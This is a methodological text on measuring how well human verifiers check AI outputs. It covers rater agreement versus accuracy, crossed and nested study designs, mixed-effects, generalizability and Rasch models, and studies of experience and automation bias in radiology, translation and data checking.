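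### Agreement without accuracy

Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two people who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would agree perfectly. A small audit shows how much agreement among verifiers can differ from agreement with a reference. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that checks AI-written explanations of credit card recommendations against the data behind them. In the audit, three people with computer science backgrounds judged whether each of 25 claims from these explanations mentioned only names and numbers that appeared in the evidence beside it. The program had passed 10 of the claims and rejected the other 15.

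The average pair of raters agreed on 74% of claims, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.48, which indicates moderate agreement. But the raters' majority verdict matched the program's on only half of the 24 claims that allowed a comparison, and Cohen's kappa between the majority and the program was 0.02, close to chance.

All three raters contradicted the program on five claims. They accepted four that it had rejected, mainly because it compared numbers as text and so treated 2400.0 and 2400.00 as different. They rejected one that it had passed, which mentioned "general purchases" although the evidence did not. The program missed this because the AI had left blank the fields that the program checks. It seems that the raters answered the question they were given correctly all five times and that the program, which served as the reference, was wrong.

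Gupta attributes most of the gap between the raters and the program to these five claims. But the majority differed from the program on 12 claims, so seven remain unexplained, and some of those may be the raters' mistakes. The kappa of 0.02 could not show whether the raters or the program was wrong. Gupta found out by reading the claims, and unanimous disagreement with a reference is a good reason to do that.

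### When more than one verdict is reasonable

The Dawid–Skene model and majority voting both assume that each output has one correct verdict and that anyone who disagrees with it is mistaken. Many researchers reject this assumption for subjective qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single person could consider several ratings correct. This can happen when the item lacks context or the instructions don't fully define the quality being rated.

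Most studies make verifiers choose one answer, which hides whether they actually disagree. If ten verifiers split evenly over an output, five may be sure that it is acceptable and five sure that it isn't, or all ten may think either verdict is reasonable and have simply picked one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can't recover these opinions from forced choices unless the instructions cover every such case, for example by offering a "maybe" option for outputs that could go either way. Researchers can also let verifiers select every answer they consider reasonable.

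Which evaluator looks best can depend on whether evaluators are compared with people's forced choices or with all the answers people found reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight AI judges on 11 rating tasks. The judge that ranked best against forced choices performed up to 30% worse than the one that ranked best against all reasonable answers. On the toxicity task, the best judge by the fuller measure ranked second to last by forced choices. A human verifier could be misjudged in the same way. Someone who resolves borderline cases differently from colleagues will often be in the minority, and the Dawid–Skene model will count those verdicts as errors.

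Disagreement can also come from a mistake rather than a difference in interpretation. In the study of an AI ordering assistant described earlier, seven of the eight disagreements arose because one annotator had missed a real defect. Researchers need evidence about why people disagreed before they decide how to handle the disagreement.

### Telling ambiguity from low skill

**Written reasons** are the most direct evidence. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) used them in *Verifying the Verifiers* to clean up 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, where the task is to decide whether a document supports a statement. They first used AI models to find 344 items where a model disagreed with the benchmark's label and gave a plausible explanation. Two annotators then judged whether each explanation was correct and whether anything about the item was debatable.

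If both annotators found the explanation correct and nothing debatable, the researchers concluded that the benchmark's label was wrong. If both found it incorrect and nothing debatable, they attributed the error to the model. They classed everything else as ambiguous. The annotators' answers matched on only 52.4% of the items, so the researchers reviewed 171 of the mismatches in another round to avoid classing annotators' slips as ambiguity.

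The researchers found 159 ambiguous items, 117 wrong labels and 68 model errors. Most often, the ambiguity came from incomplete or indirect information in the document. In other cases the verdict depended on the meaning of a phrase, on outside knowledge or on how precise a number had to be. After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous items, one specialised fact-checking model fell from second place to fifth.

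The true number of problems may be higher, because nobody inspected the items on which the AI models agreed with the label. Persuasive explanations may also have influenced the annotators. Human verifiers should therefore record their own verdicts and reasons before they see anyone else's.

Reasons can also reveal a consistent difference in standards. In another part of Gupta's audit, three raters judged whether 25 claims cited a suitable type of evidence. The program had rejected all 25. Two raters agreed with it on 92% and 96% of the claims, but the third agreed on only 71%. That rater kept accepting a table of final totals as support for a comparison between cards. Gupta considers this a looser but defensible reading of the task.

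**Repeat judgments** show how much of the disagreement comes from individual verifiers being inconsistent. Suppose verifiers change their own verdicts on 10% of outputs when they see them again some weeks later, and disagree with one another on 25%. Two verifiers with identical standards and knowledge would still disagree on about 10%, because neither is fully consistent. The other 15 points must come from lasting differences between people. Repeats can't show whether such a difference reflects a legitimate reading or a persistent misunderstanding, and they work only if the verifiers have forgotten their earlier answers.

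**Adjudication** helps settle that question. The verifiers compare their reasons, or a more experienced person reviews those reasons, and researchers record what happens to each verdict. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A verifier withdraws the verdict after seeing the evidence again | A slip |
| A verifier keeps the verdict, but the reason contradicts the evidence | A misunderstanding or missing knowledge |
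| A verifier often dissents and also does badly on known items | Low skill |
| Verifiers keep opposite verdicts, and both reasons fit the evidence | An ambiguous output or unclear instructions |

Adjudicated verdicts are no longer independent, because a confident colleague can talk a verifier out of a correct answer. Researchers should therefore calculate alpha and fit the Dawid–Skene model using the original verdicts.

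Outputs that remain ambiguous need a separate line in the results. If 75 of 100 outputs are correct, 16 are faulty and 9 could reasonably be judged correct or faulty, the system's accuracy is 75% if the ambiguous outputs count as faulty and 84% if they count as correct. Dropping the nine would give a single figure of 82% but hide how much the result depends on that choice.

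## How can verifier differences be separated from system differences?

A study comparing AI systems can have every verifier judge outputs from every system (a crossed design) or give each system its own group of verifiers (a nested design). If one system's acceptance rate is 10 points higher in a nested study, the system may be better or its verifiers may be more lenient. No statistical model can fully separate these explanations, because no verifier has judged both systems.

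### Crossed and nested designs

Suppose verifiers' acceptance rates for the same outputs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the verifier-by-system interaction (the part of a verifier's severity that changes with the system) has a standard deviation of 4 points. Three verifiers check each of two systems, and each judges enough outputs that chance differences between outputs are negligible.

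In a nested design, both kinds of variation affect every verifier's acceptance rate, so its variance is 10² + 4² = 116. Averaging over three verifiers divides this by 3, and subtracting one independent group's average from another's doubles it. The standard error of the difference between the systems is therefore

**√(2 × 116 / 3) ≈ 8.8 points**

In a crossed design, the same three people check both systems. A strict verifier lowers both acceptance rates by the same amount, so general severity cancels out and only the interaction is left:

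**√(2 × 16 / 3) ≈ 3.3 points**

A nested study would need 22 verifiers per system to be as precise as the crossed study with three people in total.

Crossing improves the comparison between systems, but it doesn't make either acceptance rate more accurate. Each rate still depends on which three people did the checking, with a standard error of √(116 / 3), or about 6.2 points. A study can therefore support a claim that one system is 5 points better than another without measuring either system's own rate accurately.

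*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* measured the benefit of having one rater score all the translations of a document, using professional translators' ratings of translations from 15 sources. It simulated many studies by sampling from these ratings, then calculated how often a second study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For English–German, giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled this probability compared with unrestricted random assignment. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from every system, but of different documents, generally helped less. This balances a rater's general harshness across systems, but not harshness towards particular kinds of text, which sharing the document also balances.

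Researchers can try to repair a poor assignment afterwards by standardising the scores, which means subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by the standard deviation. In the translation data, this helped most when the assignment was poor and less when it was already good. In a fully nested study, where each verifier sees only one system, standardising would remove the difference researchers wanted to measure, because setting every verifier's average to zero also sets every system's average to zero.

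### Partial overlap, random assignment and order

Full crossing often costs too much or takes more time than specialists have. Partial overlap can still link verifiers who judge different sets of systems. Suppose verifier 1 accepts 80% of system X's outputs and 70% of system Y's, while verifier 2 accepts 60% of system Y's and 65% of system Z's. Verifier 2 is 10 points stricter on Y, the system they share. By verifier 1's standards, Z would score about 75%, which puts it between X and Y.

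Such a link is weaker than a direct comparison because it assumes that verifier 2 is also 10 points stricter on the other systems. With the standard deviations used above, comparing X with Z through Y has a standard error of 8 points. The standard error would be 5.7 points if one person had checked both systems, and 15.2 if the two verifiers had no system in common. Longer chains add more error.

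The English–German translation study rotated its seven raters, A to G, through seven sets of documents. Raters A, B and C judged the first set, B, C and D the second, and so on until G, A and B judged the last. Shared documents therefore linked all seven raters, directly or through other raters. The English–Chinese raters worked in two groups of three with no documents in common. Each group judged every system, so the comparison of systems was still fair, but nobody could tell whether one group was harsher than the other.

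If verifiers choose their own work, the lenient ones may end up with the easy outputs or with most of one system's outputs. Random assignment removes such patterns on average, though a single study can still be unbalanced by chance. Randomly assigning each verifier to one system leaves the 8.8-point standard error unchanged, so it is better to give each verifier a random share of every system's outputs.

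When a verifier in a crossed design checks several systems' answers to the same question, the first answer takes the most work, and by the second the verifier may already know what to look for. If system X always comes first, verifiers will catch more of system Y's errors and Y will look worse. Researchers can balance the order with a Latin square, in which each system appears equally often in each position. With three systems, one verifier sees them in the order X, Y, Z, another in the order Y, Z, X and a third in the order Z, X, Y.

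Leaving time between sessions also helps. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same case. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* used a four-week gap and also balanced the order of conditions. Sixteen radiologists each read 30 prostate scans twice, with AI help for half of the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second. Any general improvement between sessions therefore affected readings with and without AI equally.

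### Mixed-effects regression

A mixed-effects regression estimates the difference between systems while allowing for the people and tasks involved. A task here means the question or document that every system receives. If P is the probability that verifier v accepts system s's output for task t, one version of the model is

**log[P / (1 − P)] = βₛ + uᵥ + wᵥₛ + hₜ + gₜₛ**

The left side is the log-odds of acceptance. On the right, βₛ is the system's effect, uᵥ is the verifier's general leniency, and wᵥₛ is the verifier-by-system interaction. The term hₜ reflects how easily outputs for this task are accepted, whichever system produced them, and gₜₛ reflects whether this system does unusually well or badly on the task.

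The model estimates a separate βₛ for each system. It treats the other terms as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero and estimates how widely each one varies. The main result is the difference between two systems' β values. Its standard error depends on the number of verifiers and tasks as well as the number of verdicts. A difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 1.65, which would raise an acceptance rate of 70% to 79%.

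*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) used the equivalent model for graded scores. Sixty online workers rated the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries by four AI systems, along with human-written reference summaries. Steen and Markert then used the fitted model to simulate studies of equally good systems, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three people made all the judgments, a standard test reported a difference in about 40% of these studies, rather than the 5% it should have.

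Each simulated person judged every system, so general harshness could not have favoured one system. The main problem was that people preferred different systems, and the test counted each person's repeated preference as new evidence. With 60 people each judging a small share of the summaries, the false alarm rate was only about 3 percentage points too high.

Readers of published studies often can't check for this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarisers from 2017 to 2019, and only 26 fully described how many annotators took part and who judged what. Besides mixed-effects models, they suggest dividing the work into blocks that each have their own documents and annotators but include every system, then averaging the scores within each block and applying a simple test to the averages. They call a design nested when each annotator has separate documents, but every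 annotator in it still judges every system.

### Multi-reader multi-case studies

Radiology researchers have long used crossed designs to compare ways of taking or reading medical images. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists read the same patients' images under each condition, for example with and without AI assistance. Researchers already know each patient's diagnosis from another source, so they can calculate every reader's accuracy under every condition. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, describe the standard model:

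**Aₛᵥ = μ + τₛ + Rᵥ + (τR)ₛᵥ + εₛᵥ**

Aₛᵥ is reader v's accuracy under condition s, often measured as the area under the curve (AUC) described earlier. It depends on an overall average μ, the condition's effect τₛ, the reader's general skill Rᵥ, the reader-by-condition interaction and an error ε. The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. The method also works for sensitivity and specificity, so researchers with suitable known items could use it to compare error-detection rates (r) across AI systems.

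Hillis and Schartz show how a crossed study can require fewer readings, using data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. For an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a crossed study would need 8 readers and 134 cases, or 2,144 readings in all. A nested study with about the same number of cases would need 20 readers and 2,700 readings.

Adding cases can only partly make up for a shortage of readers. In the same example, six readers would need 170 cases and five would need 213, but with three readers even 2,000 cases would be too few. With so few readers, researchers have little evidence of how much the difference between conditions varies from person to person, so they must allow for a wide range. In the earlier example with an interaction of 4 points, the difference would typically have to be about 14 points to be significant at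 the 5% level with three crossed verifiers, but only about 5 points with eight.

These calculations assume that the conclusion should apply to similar readers elsewhere, and Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for that purpose. If the conclusion only has to hold for the five people in the study, the number of cases needed falls from 213 to 126. A company that always uses the same small team might accept this narrower conclusion, as long as it repeats the evaluation when the team changes.

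The FDA notes that fully crossed studies have the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases. It also accepts other designs, for example when several clinicians can't practically read the same patient's images during normal care.

A crossed design does not guarantee a correct analysis. A commentary criticises *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study that compared 11 radiologists with commercial AI software. The radiologists read many of the same 50 cases, but the study treated the resulting 16,000 or so findings as independent, so it probably overstated its statistical significance. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection, found that every included study had readers interpret the same cases with and without AI. None of the studies reported the reader-level data needed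 to combine the results properly, so the review's confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among its sources and predicts how reliable a different study design would be. For systems (s), tasks (t) and verifiers (v), a score is the sum of an overall average and seven effects:

**X = μ + S + T + V + ST + SV + TV + STV**

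S, T and V stand for the general effects of the system, task and verifier. Pairs of letters stand for two-way interactions, and STV combines the three-way interaction with leftover noise. Researchers estimate the variance of each effect, written σ²ₛ, σ²ₛᵥ and so on.

When every verifier judges every system on every task, T, V and TV affect all the systems equally and cancel out of a comparison. With nₜ tasks and nᵥ verifiers, the error variance that remains is

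**σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ = σ²ₛₜ / nₜ + σ²ₛᵥ / nᵥ + σ²ₛₜᵥ / (nₜnᵥ)**

The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between them:

**G = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₑᵣᵣₒᵣ)**

Researchers can use variances estimated from a pilot study to calculate G for designs they haven't tried. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for systems' true acceptance rates, 4 for the verifier-by-system interaction, 20 for the system-by-task interaction and 30 for the leftover noise. The last two values are plausible for accept-or-reject verdicts.

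| Design | Verdicts per system | G |
|---|---|---|
| 3 verifiers, all judging the same 100 tasks | 300 | 0.67 |
| 3 verifiers, each judging 100 different tasks | 300 | 0.72 |
| 10 verifiers, each judging 30 different tasks | 300 | 0.81 |
| 3 verifiers, all judging the same 1,000 tasks | 3,000 | 0.81 |

In all four designs, every verifier judges every system. Ten verifiers with 300 verdicts per system reach the same G as three verifiers with 3,000. With three verifiers, G could not exceed 0.82 however many tasks they judged, because extra tasks do not reduce the error from the verifier-by-system interaction. Anand makes the same argument about benchmarks that use AI judges, where researchers often respond to noisy results by adding questions.

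G can be very imprecise when a study includes few systems. Anand points out that the estimate of variance between systems depends on the number of systems, however many verdicts each receives. With only two systems, the estimate comes from a single difference. The error variance is then more useful than G, because researchers can compare it directly with the smallest difference they care about.

### The many-facet Rasch model

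The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing, where examiners grade essays and spoken answers. It puts the quality of each output and the severity of each verifier on one scale. If Pₖ is the probability that a verifier gives grade k, then

**log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = q − d − s − bₖ**

Here q is the quality of the output, s is the severity of the verifier and d is the difficulty of the criterion. The model includes d because a high grade for completeness may be harder to get than one for grammar. The threshold bₖ reflects how hard it is to move from grade k − 1 to grade k. The model estimates all of these together from the grades.

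The same difference in severity affects verdicts on some outputs more than on others. For accept-or-reject verdicts with d and b set to zero, a verifier with a severity of 0 accepts an output of quality 1 about 73% of the time, while a verifier with a severity of 1 accepts it 50% of the time. For an output of quality 3, the figures are 95% and 88%. A single percentage-point correction for each verifier would therefore not be accurate across outputs of different quality.

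The statistical model also helps researchers find faults in the grading scale. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) analysed how nine language models rated social media comments for signs of hate speech. The language models agreed fairly well on the question about violence, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, but the thresholds between the five possible answers were out of order. This suggests that the language models weren't using the answers as five clear steps. Sachdeva and Boudol treat such poor fit as information about the raters or the question, not as a reason to change the statistical model.

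In its basic form, the model assumes that verifiers differ only in severity and that each verifier's severity is constant. The careless verifier B from the first section violates the first assumption because B is harsher than verifier A on correct outputs and more lenient on faulty ones. A single severity value can't describe this pattern, but the Dawid–Skene model can.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes versions that relax these assumptions, including some that let verifiers differ in consistency as well as severity. It also notes that common versions treat a verifier's severity as constant across pieces of work and throughout the rating sequence. A verifier's severity could easily change as they tire. More flexible models need more verdicts per verifier, and a small study may not collect enough.

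### A reanalysis of human ratings of summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI had published with its research on training summarisers from human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 17 AI models or variants, from human writers, and from a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The paper reports 6,312 ratings of 639 summaries, but elsewhere gives 639 as the number of articles.

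T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models, followed by a model trained to imitate the human-written summaries and then one trained on human feedback. After the adjustment for raters, the model trained on human feedback and a smaller one trained the same way scored above all the other models and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that raw scores can lead developers to choose the wrong system.

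The data only weakly support the new ranking. Many summaries had a single rater, so that rater's severity had to be estimated from other summaries. When a summary had at least two raters, their agreement was low to moderate, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. If the ratings were split evenly, there would be only about 22 per rater for each system.

A more basic problem is that they fitted the model separately for each system. They tried including the system as a facet, which would have put all the systems on one scale, but the data could not identify the model's parameters. A Rasch model determines only differences, so each separate fit has its own zero point. If that point depends on the average severity of the raters in the fit, it can shift when a different group rates another system. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that researchers can't compare values from two separately fitted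 scales until they link the scales, for instance by lining up a question that both include, or anchor one scale to values from the other.

The assignment of raters is another reason for doubt. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so the design was close to crossed. A generally harsh rater would have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, and correcting for that should hardly have changed the ranking. The change probably came from something else, such as raters who were harsher on particular systems, differences in how raters used the seven grades, the separate zero points or chance. Part of the change had nothing to do with raters, since the larger human-feedback model had already risen from third place to second in a simpler model that ignored them.

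The top position also depends heavily on one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that the raters who scored the winning model were severe, and they single out Rater 10, who also tended to stay in the middle of the scale. Rater 10 may have been unfairly harsh on that model or may have noticed real faults in it. The adjustment assumes that Rater 10 was unfairly harsh, but the ratings cannot confirm this.

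Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not test whether the change in ranking is larger than chance would produce. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, ran such a test on a ranking of 12 AI essay graders by their agreement with human scores. Adjusting for severity reversed the order of some graders, but no reversal was larger than chance could explain. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's analysis, which they call a proof of concept, shows that the choice of statistical model can change which system ranks first, but it doesn't establish that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries.

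### Errors that all verifiers share

All three models correct only for differences between verifiers. In the Rasch equation, adding 1 to every output's quality and 1 to every verifier's severity leaves q − s unchanged, so the model predicts the same verdicts. The data therefore fit a strict panel judging good outputs just as well as a lenient panel judging poor ones.

Researchers usually separate verifier differences from system differences by convention, treating the rater of average severity as the standard. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of essays by language learners, calculates a "fair average", which is the score an essay would get from such a rater. This is fair to students whose essays happened to go to a harsh rater, but if the raters as a whole are too lenient, the fair average will be too high.

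Sunkavalli compared the severity of graders on essays from a Brazilian school-leaving exam. The harshest and most lenient graders differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. This relative gap was the same whether Sunkavalli measured severity from the human scores or from the graders' own average. The choice of baseline changed only the zero point, which determines whether a given grader counts as too harsh in absolute terms. Having each grader score the essays again made the results more stable but not more accurate.

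Items with known answers can provide a fixed reference point for judging how strict verifiers are. In Sunkavalli's study, comparing each grader with human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. At one pass mark, it reduced the share of wrongly failed essays from 56% to 10% in the worst case. For human verifiers, the equivalent is for everyone to judge the same known-correct and known-faulty items. This shows whether the average verifier is too strict, and whether someone who rejects more than the others is harsh or simply catches more errors. A severity adjustment would move both the harsh verifier and the one who catches more errors towards the average, discarding some of the best verdicts in the study.

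Shared errors can also favour one system. If every verifier finds system X's mistakes harder to spot than system Y's, the models' estimates of X's quality will be too high relative to Y's, even in a crossed design. Researchers therefore need to estimate r separately for each system.

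## Does a verifier's experience matter, and how should results be split by it?

Suppose novices catch 40% of a system's errors and experts catch 80%, whichever system they check. If novices do 80% of the checking for system X, its verifiers catch 48% of the errors (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.80). If novices do 20% of the checking for system Y, its verifiers catch 72%. This difference comes entirely from who did the checking, but it makes Y's errors seem easier to notice.

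The mix of verifiers also shifts acceptance rates. For example, systems X and Y might both be right 80% of the time, with all verifiers accepting 90% of correct outputs. If fewer experts check X, and its verifiers therefore accept 50% of its wrong outputs compared with 30% of Y's, the overall acceptance rate will be 82% for X and 78% for Y, even though the two systems are equally accurate.

Researchers can remove this effect by reweighting. They first calculate the error-detection rate r for each experience stratum, meaning a group of verifiers with similar experience. They then average the strata with the same weights for every system:

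**r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …**

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, X and Y both get 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 60%. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to compare death rates in countries with different mixes of ages.

The weights should match the people who will check the system in practice. A company whose checkers are 90% novices should expect them to catch 44% of the errors, not 60%. The weights can also change which system's errors seem easier to catch. Suppose novices catch 50% of the errors of a third system, Z, and experts catch 65%. An even mix of verifiers would catch 57.5% of Z's errors and 60% of X's, but a group with 80% novices would catch 53% of Z's and 48% of X's. This reversal reflects a real difference between the systems, so researchers should publish the results for each stratum as well as the average.

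Reweighting makes estimates less precise when one stratum checked few of a system's items. With 100 known-faulty items per system and one verdict on each, the reweighted difference between X and Y has a standard error of 7.9 points. It would be 6.3 points if each stratum had judged half of each system's items. If no experts checked X, reweighting is impossible. Reweighting also corrects only for the experience that researchers recorded, and two experts with equal experience may still differ in skill. Having the same verifiers check every system avoids most of these problems.

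### Where experience makes a difference

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. Every mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), gives the size of each experience group and puts the most experienced group's average at more than 15 years.

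| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions (standard deviation) | Accuracy with wrong suggestions (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% (11.7) | 19.8% (14.0) |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% (10.1) | 24.8% (11.6) |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% (4.2) | 45.5% (9.1) |

A radiologist who gives the right category when the suggestion is correct has in effect accepted it, so the first column corresponds to the correct-acceptance rate a. The second column is a lower bound on r, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong category.

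With correct suggestions, the least and most experienced groups differed by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. With wrong suggestions, the gap was 25.7 points, more than four times its standard error of about 6. Researchers who had used only correct suggestions would have concluded that experience made no difference.

Overall accuracy would have hidden much of the gap too. When 30% of suggestions are wrong, the figures in the table imply an overall accuracy of 62% for the least experienced group and 71% for the most experienced. If only 5% were wrong and nothing else changed, overall accuracy would be 77% and 80%.

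Most of the evidence that experience helped comes from the five most experienced radiologists. The two less experienced groups differed by 5 points on the wrong suggestions, with a standard error of about 5.5, so these results don't clearly show a gradual advantage. However, Dratsch and colleagues also measured how strongly readers leaned towards suggestions that were too high. The scores were 4.0, 2.4 and 1.2 from the least to the most experienced group, which suggests a steady decline with experience.

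Because every reading came with a suggestion, the experiment can't separate resistance to bad advice from better diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experience can matter, but its percentages are poor estimates of r for routine screening.

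*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used real software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Nine readers judged 20 scans twice, once with the software's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. The software raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Three readers were trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists.

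When the trainees judged the places that the software falsely marked as aneurysms, they were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments without the software, but in only 7 with its marks in view. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the qualified radiologists and stayed at 19 for the neuroradiologists.

This pattern did not show in the pooled results. Specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom readers correctly cleared, was 0.79 both with and without the software. With the software, it fell from 0.81 to 0.66 among trainees but rose from 0.70 to 0.79 among radiologists and from 0.88 to 0.94 among neuroradiologists. None of these changes was significant on its own, as expected with three readers per group. The trainees also gained most from the software, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But Kim and colleagues chose scans on which the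 software had correctly found an aneurysm or raised a false alarm, not scans on which it had missed one, so the trainees may have more trouble when the software misses an aneurysm.

### Professional translators and crowd workers

In an older example from machine translation, the verifiers' backgrounds differed more. Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers ranked an AI system called THUNLP first out of ten, while the professionals ranked it seventh. One of the two human translations ranked seventh with the crowd workers and second with the professionals.

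The crowd workers also saw smaller differences between translations than the professionals did. For English–German, their average scores for the ten sets of translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide. Careless verifiers compress differences in this way, as verifier B did in the first section. The professionals' averages were more precise because each segment had three ratings instead of one, but averaging more ratings doesn't normally widen the range of average scores. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers favoured literal translations because these are easier to rate.

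Evaluators now usually ask people to mark individual errors in a translation. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes two such methods as de facto gold standards at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which Freitag and colleagues adapted for their 2021 study, annotators label every error with a category and a severity. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), they mark errors without categories and then give an overall score. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) still used professional annotators, with guidelines adapted from the 2021 study. WMT works on a much larger scale. Its 2026 evaluation of 48 systems used ESA and had 383 annotators, according to *In the Blind* (2026).

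The choice of annotators still matters when they are asked to mark errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, in-house annotators whose advanced English the researchers had verified used ESA on English–Russian translations that WMT's annotators had already judged. The new group marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's annotators. By overall score, one system fell from second to fifth and another rose from fourth to second. The new scores also separated the eight sets of translations into six statistically distinct groups, up from two.

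Better qualifications may not fully explain the extra marks, because the new annotators spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's annotators. Some of the extra marks could be false alarms, since there were no known errors to check them against. Professional linguists who annotated the same translations with a more detailed method marked only 65% of the errors the in-house group had found. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, which makes one of the ranked systems, though that system came fourth or fifth in overall score with every group of annotators.

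### When experience predicts little

The largest study of radiologists found no reliable link between experience and the benefit of AI help. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. For each of 15 findings, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart, the radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100. Their error was the difference between their answer and the average answer of five specialists, and the benefit of AI was how much it reduced that error.

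The benefit ranged from a reduction of 1.4 points for one radiologist to an increase of 1.3 for another. Yu and colleagues tried to predict it from years of practice, specialisation in chest imaging and use of AI tools, which 136 of the radiologists had reported in a survey. As a benchmark, they split these radiologists into halves by the benefit itself, and the halves averaged 0.47 and −0.36. When they split them by predicted benefit instead, the group expected to benefit more averaged 0.07 and the other group 0.09. Each average had a margin of about 0.32 either way, so a moderate difference between the groups remains possible.

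This doesn't contradict the mammography experiment, because a person's accuracy is different from how much AI improves it. Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who made smaller errors without AI also made smaller errors with it, although their unassisted skill did not predict how much they would gain. When the radiologists were split into five groups by unassisted error, the average error with AI rose from about 8 in the group with the smallest unassisted errors to about 15 in the group with the largest.

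The AI was also rarely badly wrong. The analysis included more than 176,000 judgments where the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' answer, and only 371 where it was more than 80 points away. In those 371, AI help increased the radiologists' error by an average of 16.8 points. An average over all judgments says little about cases where the AI is badly wrong, and the mammography experiment found its large difference when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

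*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. In the study, 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers believed that an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and inserted the errors. The researchers scored seven answers per person, four on wrong figures and three on correct ones. Among the 1,230 workers whose answers to an earlier questionnaire about AI were available, the sceptics missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. The effects of age, sex and ethnicity were mixed.

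These results can't show whether attitude matters more than experience, because the analysis didn't include experience and no domain experts took part. Knowledge does seem to have mattered for some items. The workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Only 21% of answers were right for one figure that was correct but took specialist knowledge of emissions accounting to verify.

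The sceptics' advantage may also depend on the share of figures that were wrong. They rejected more figures of both kinds, which helps when most figures are wrong. Suppose a sceptic accepts 75% of correct figures (a = 0.75) and rejects 75% of wrong ones (r = 0.75), while an enthusiast has an a of 0.85 and an r of 0.60. With four wrong figures for every three correct ones, the sceptic is right 75% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If only 10% of the figures were wrong, the sceptic would still be right 75% of the time, but the enthusiast would be right 82.5%. The two are almost equally good at telling wrong figures from correct ones (d′ is 1.35 and 1.29), and differ mainly in how readily they reject.

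| Study | People compared | Outcome | Did experience matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Radiologists at three levels of experience | Accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions | Yes, with wrong suggestions |
| Kim and colleagues | Trainees, radiologists and neuroradiologists | Response to false alarms | Probably, but there were few readers |
| Freitag and colleagues | Crowd workers and professional translators | Scores and rankings of systems | Yes |
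| Yu and colleagues | Radiologists with different careers | Change in error with AI help | No clear effect |
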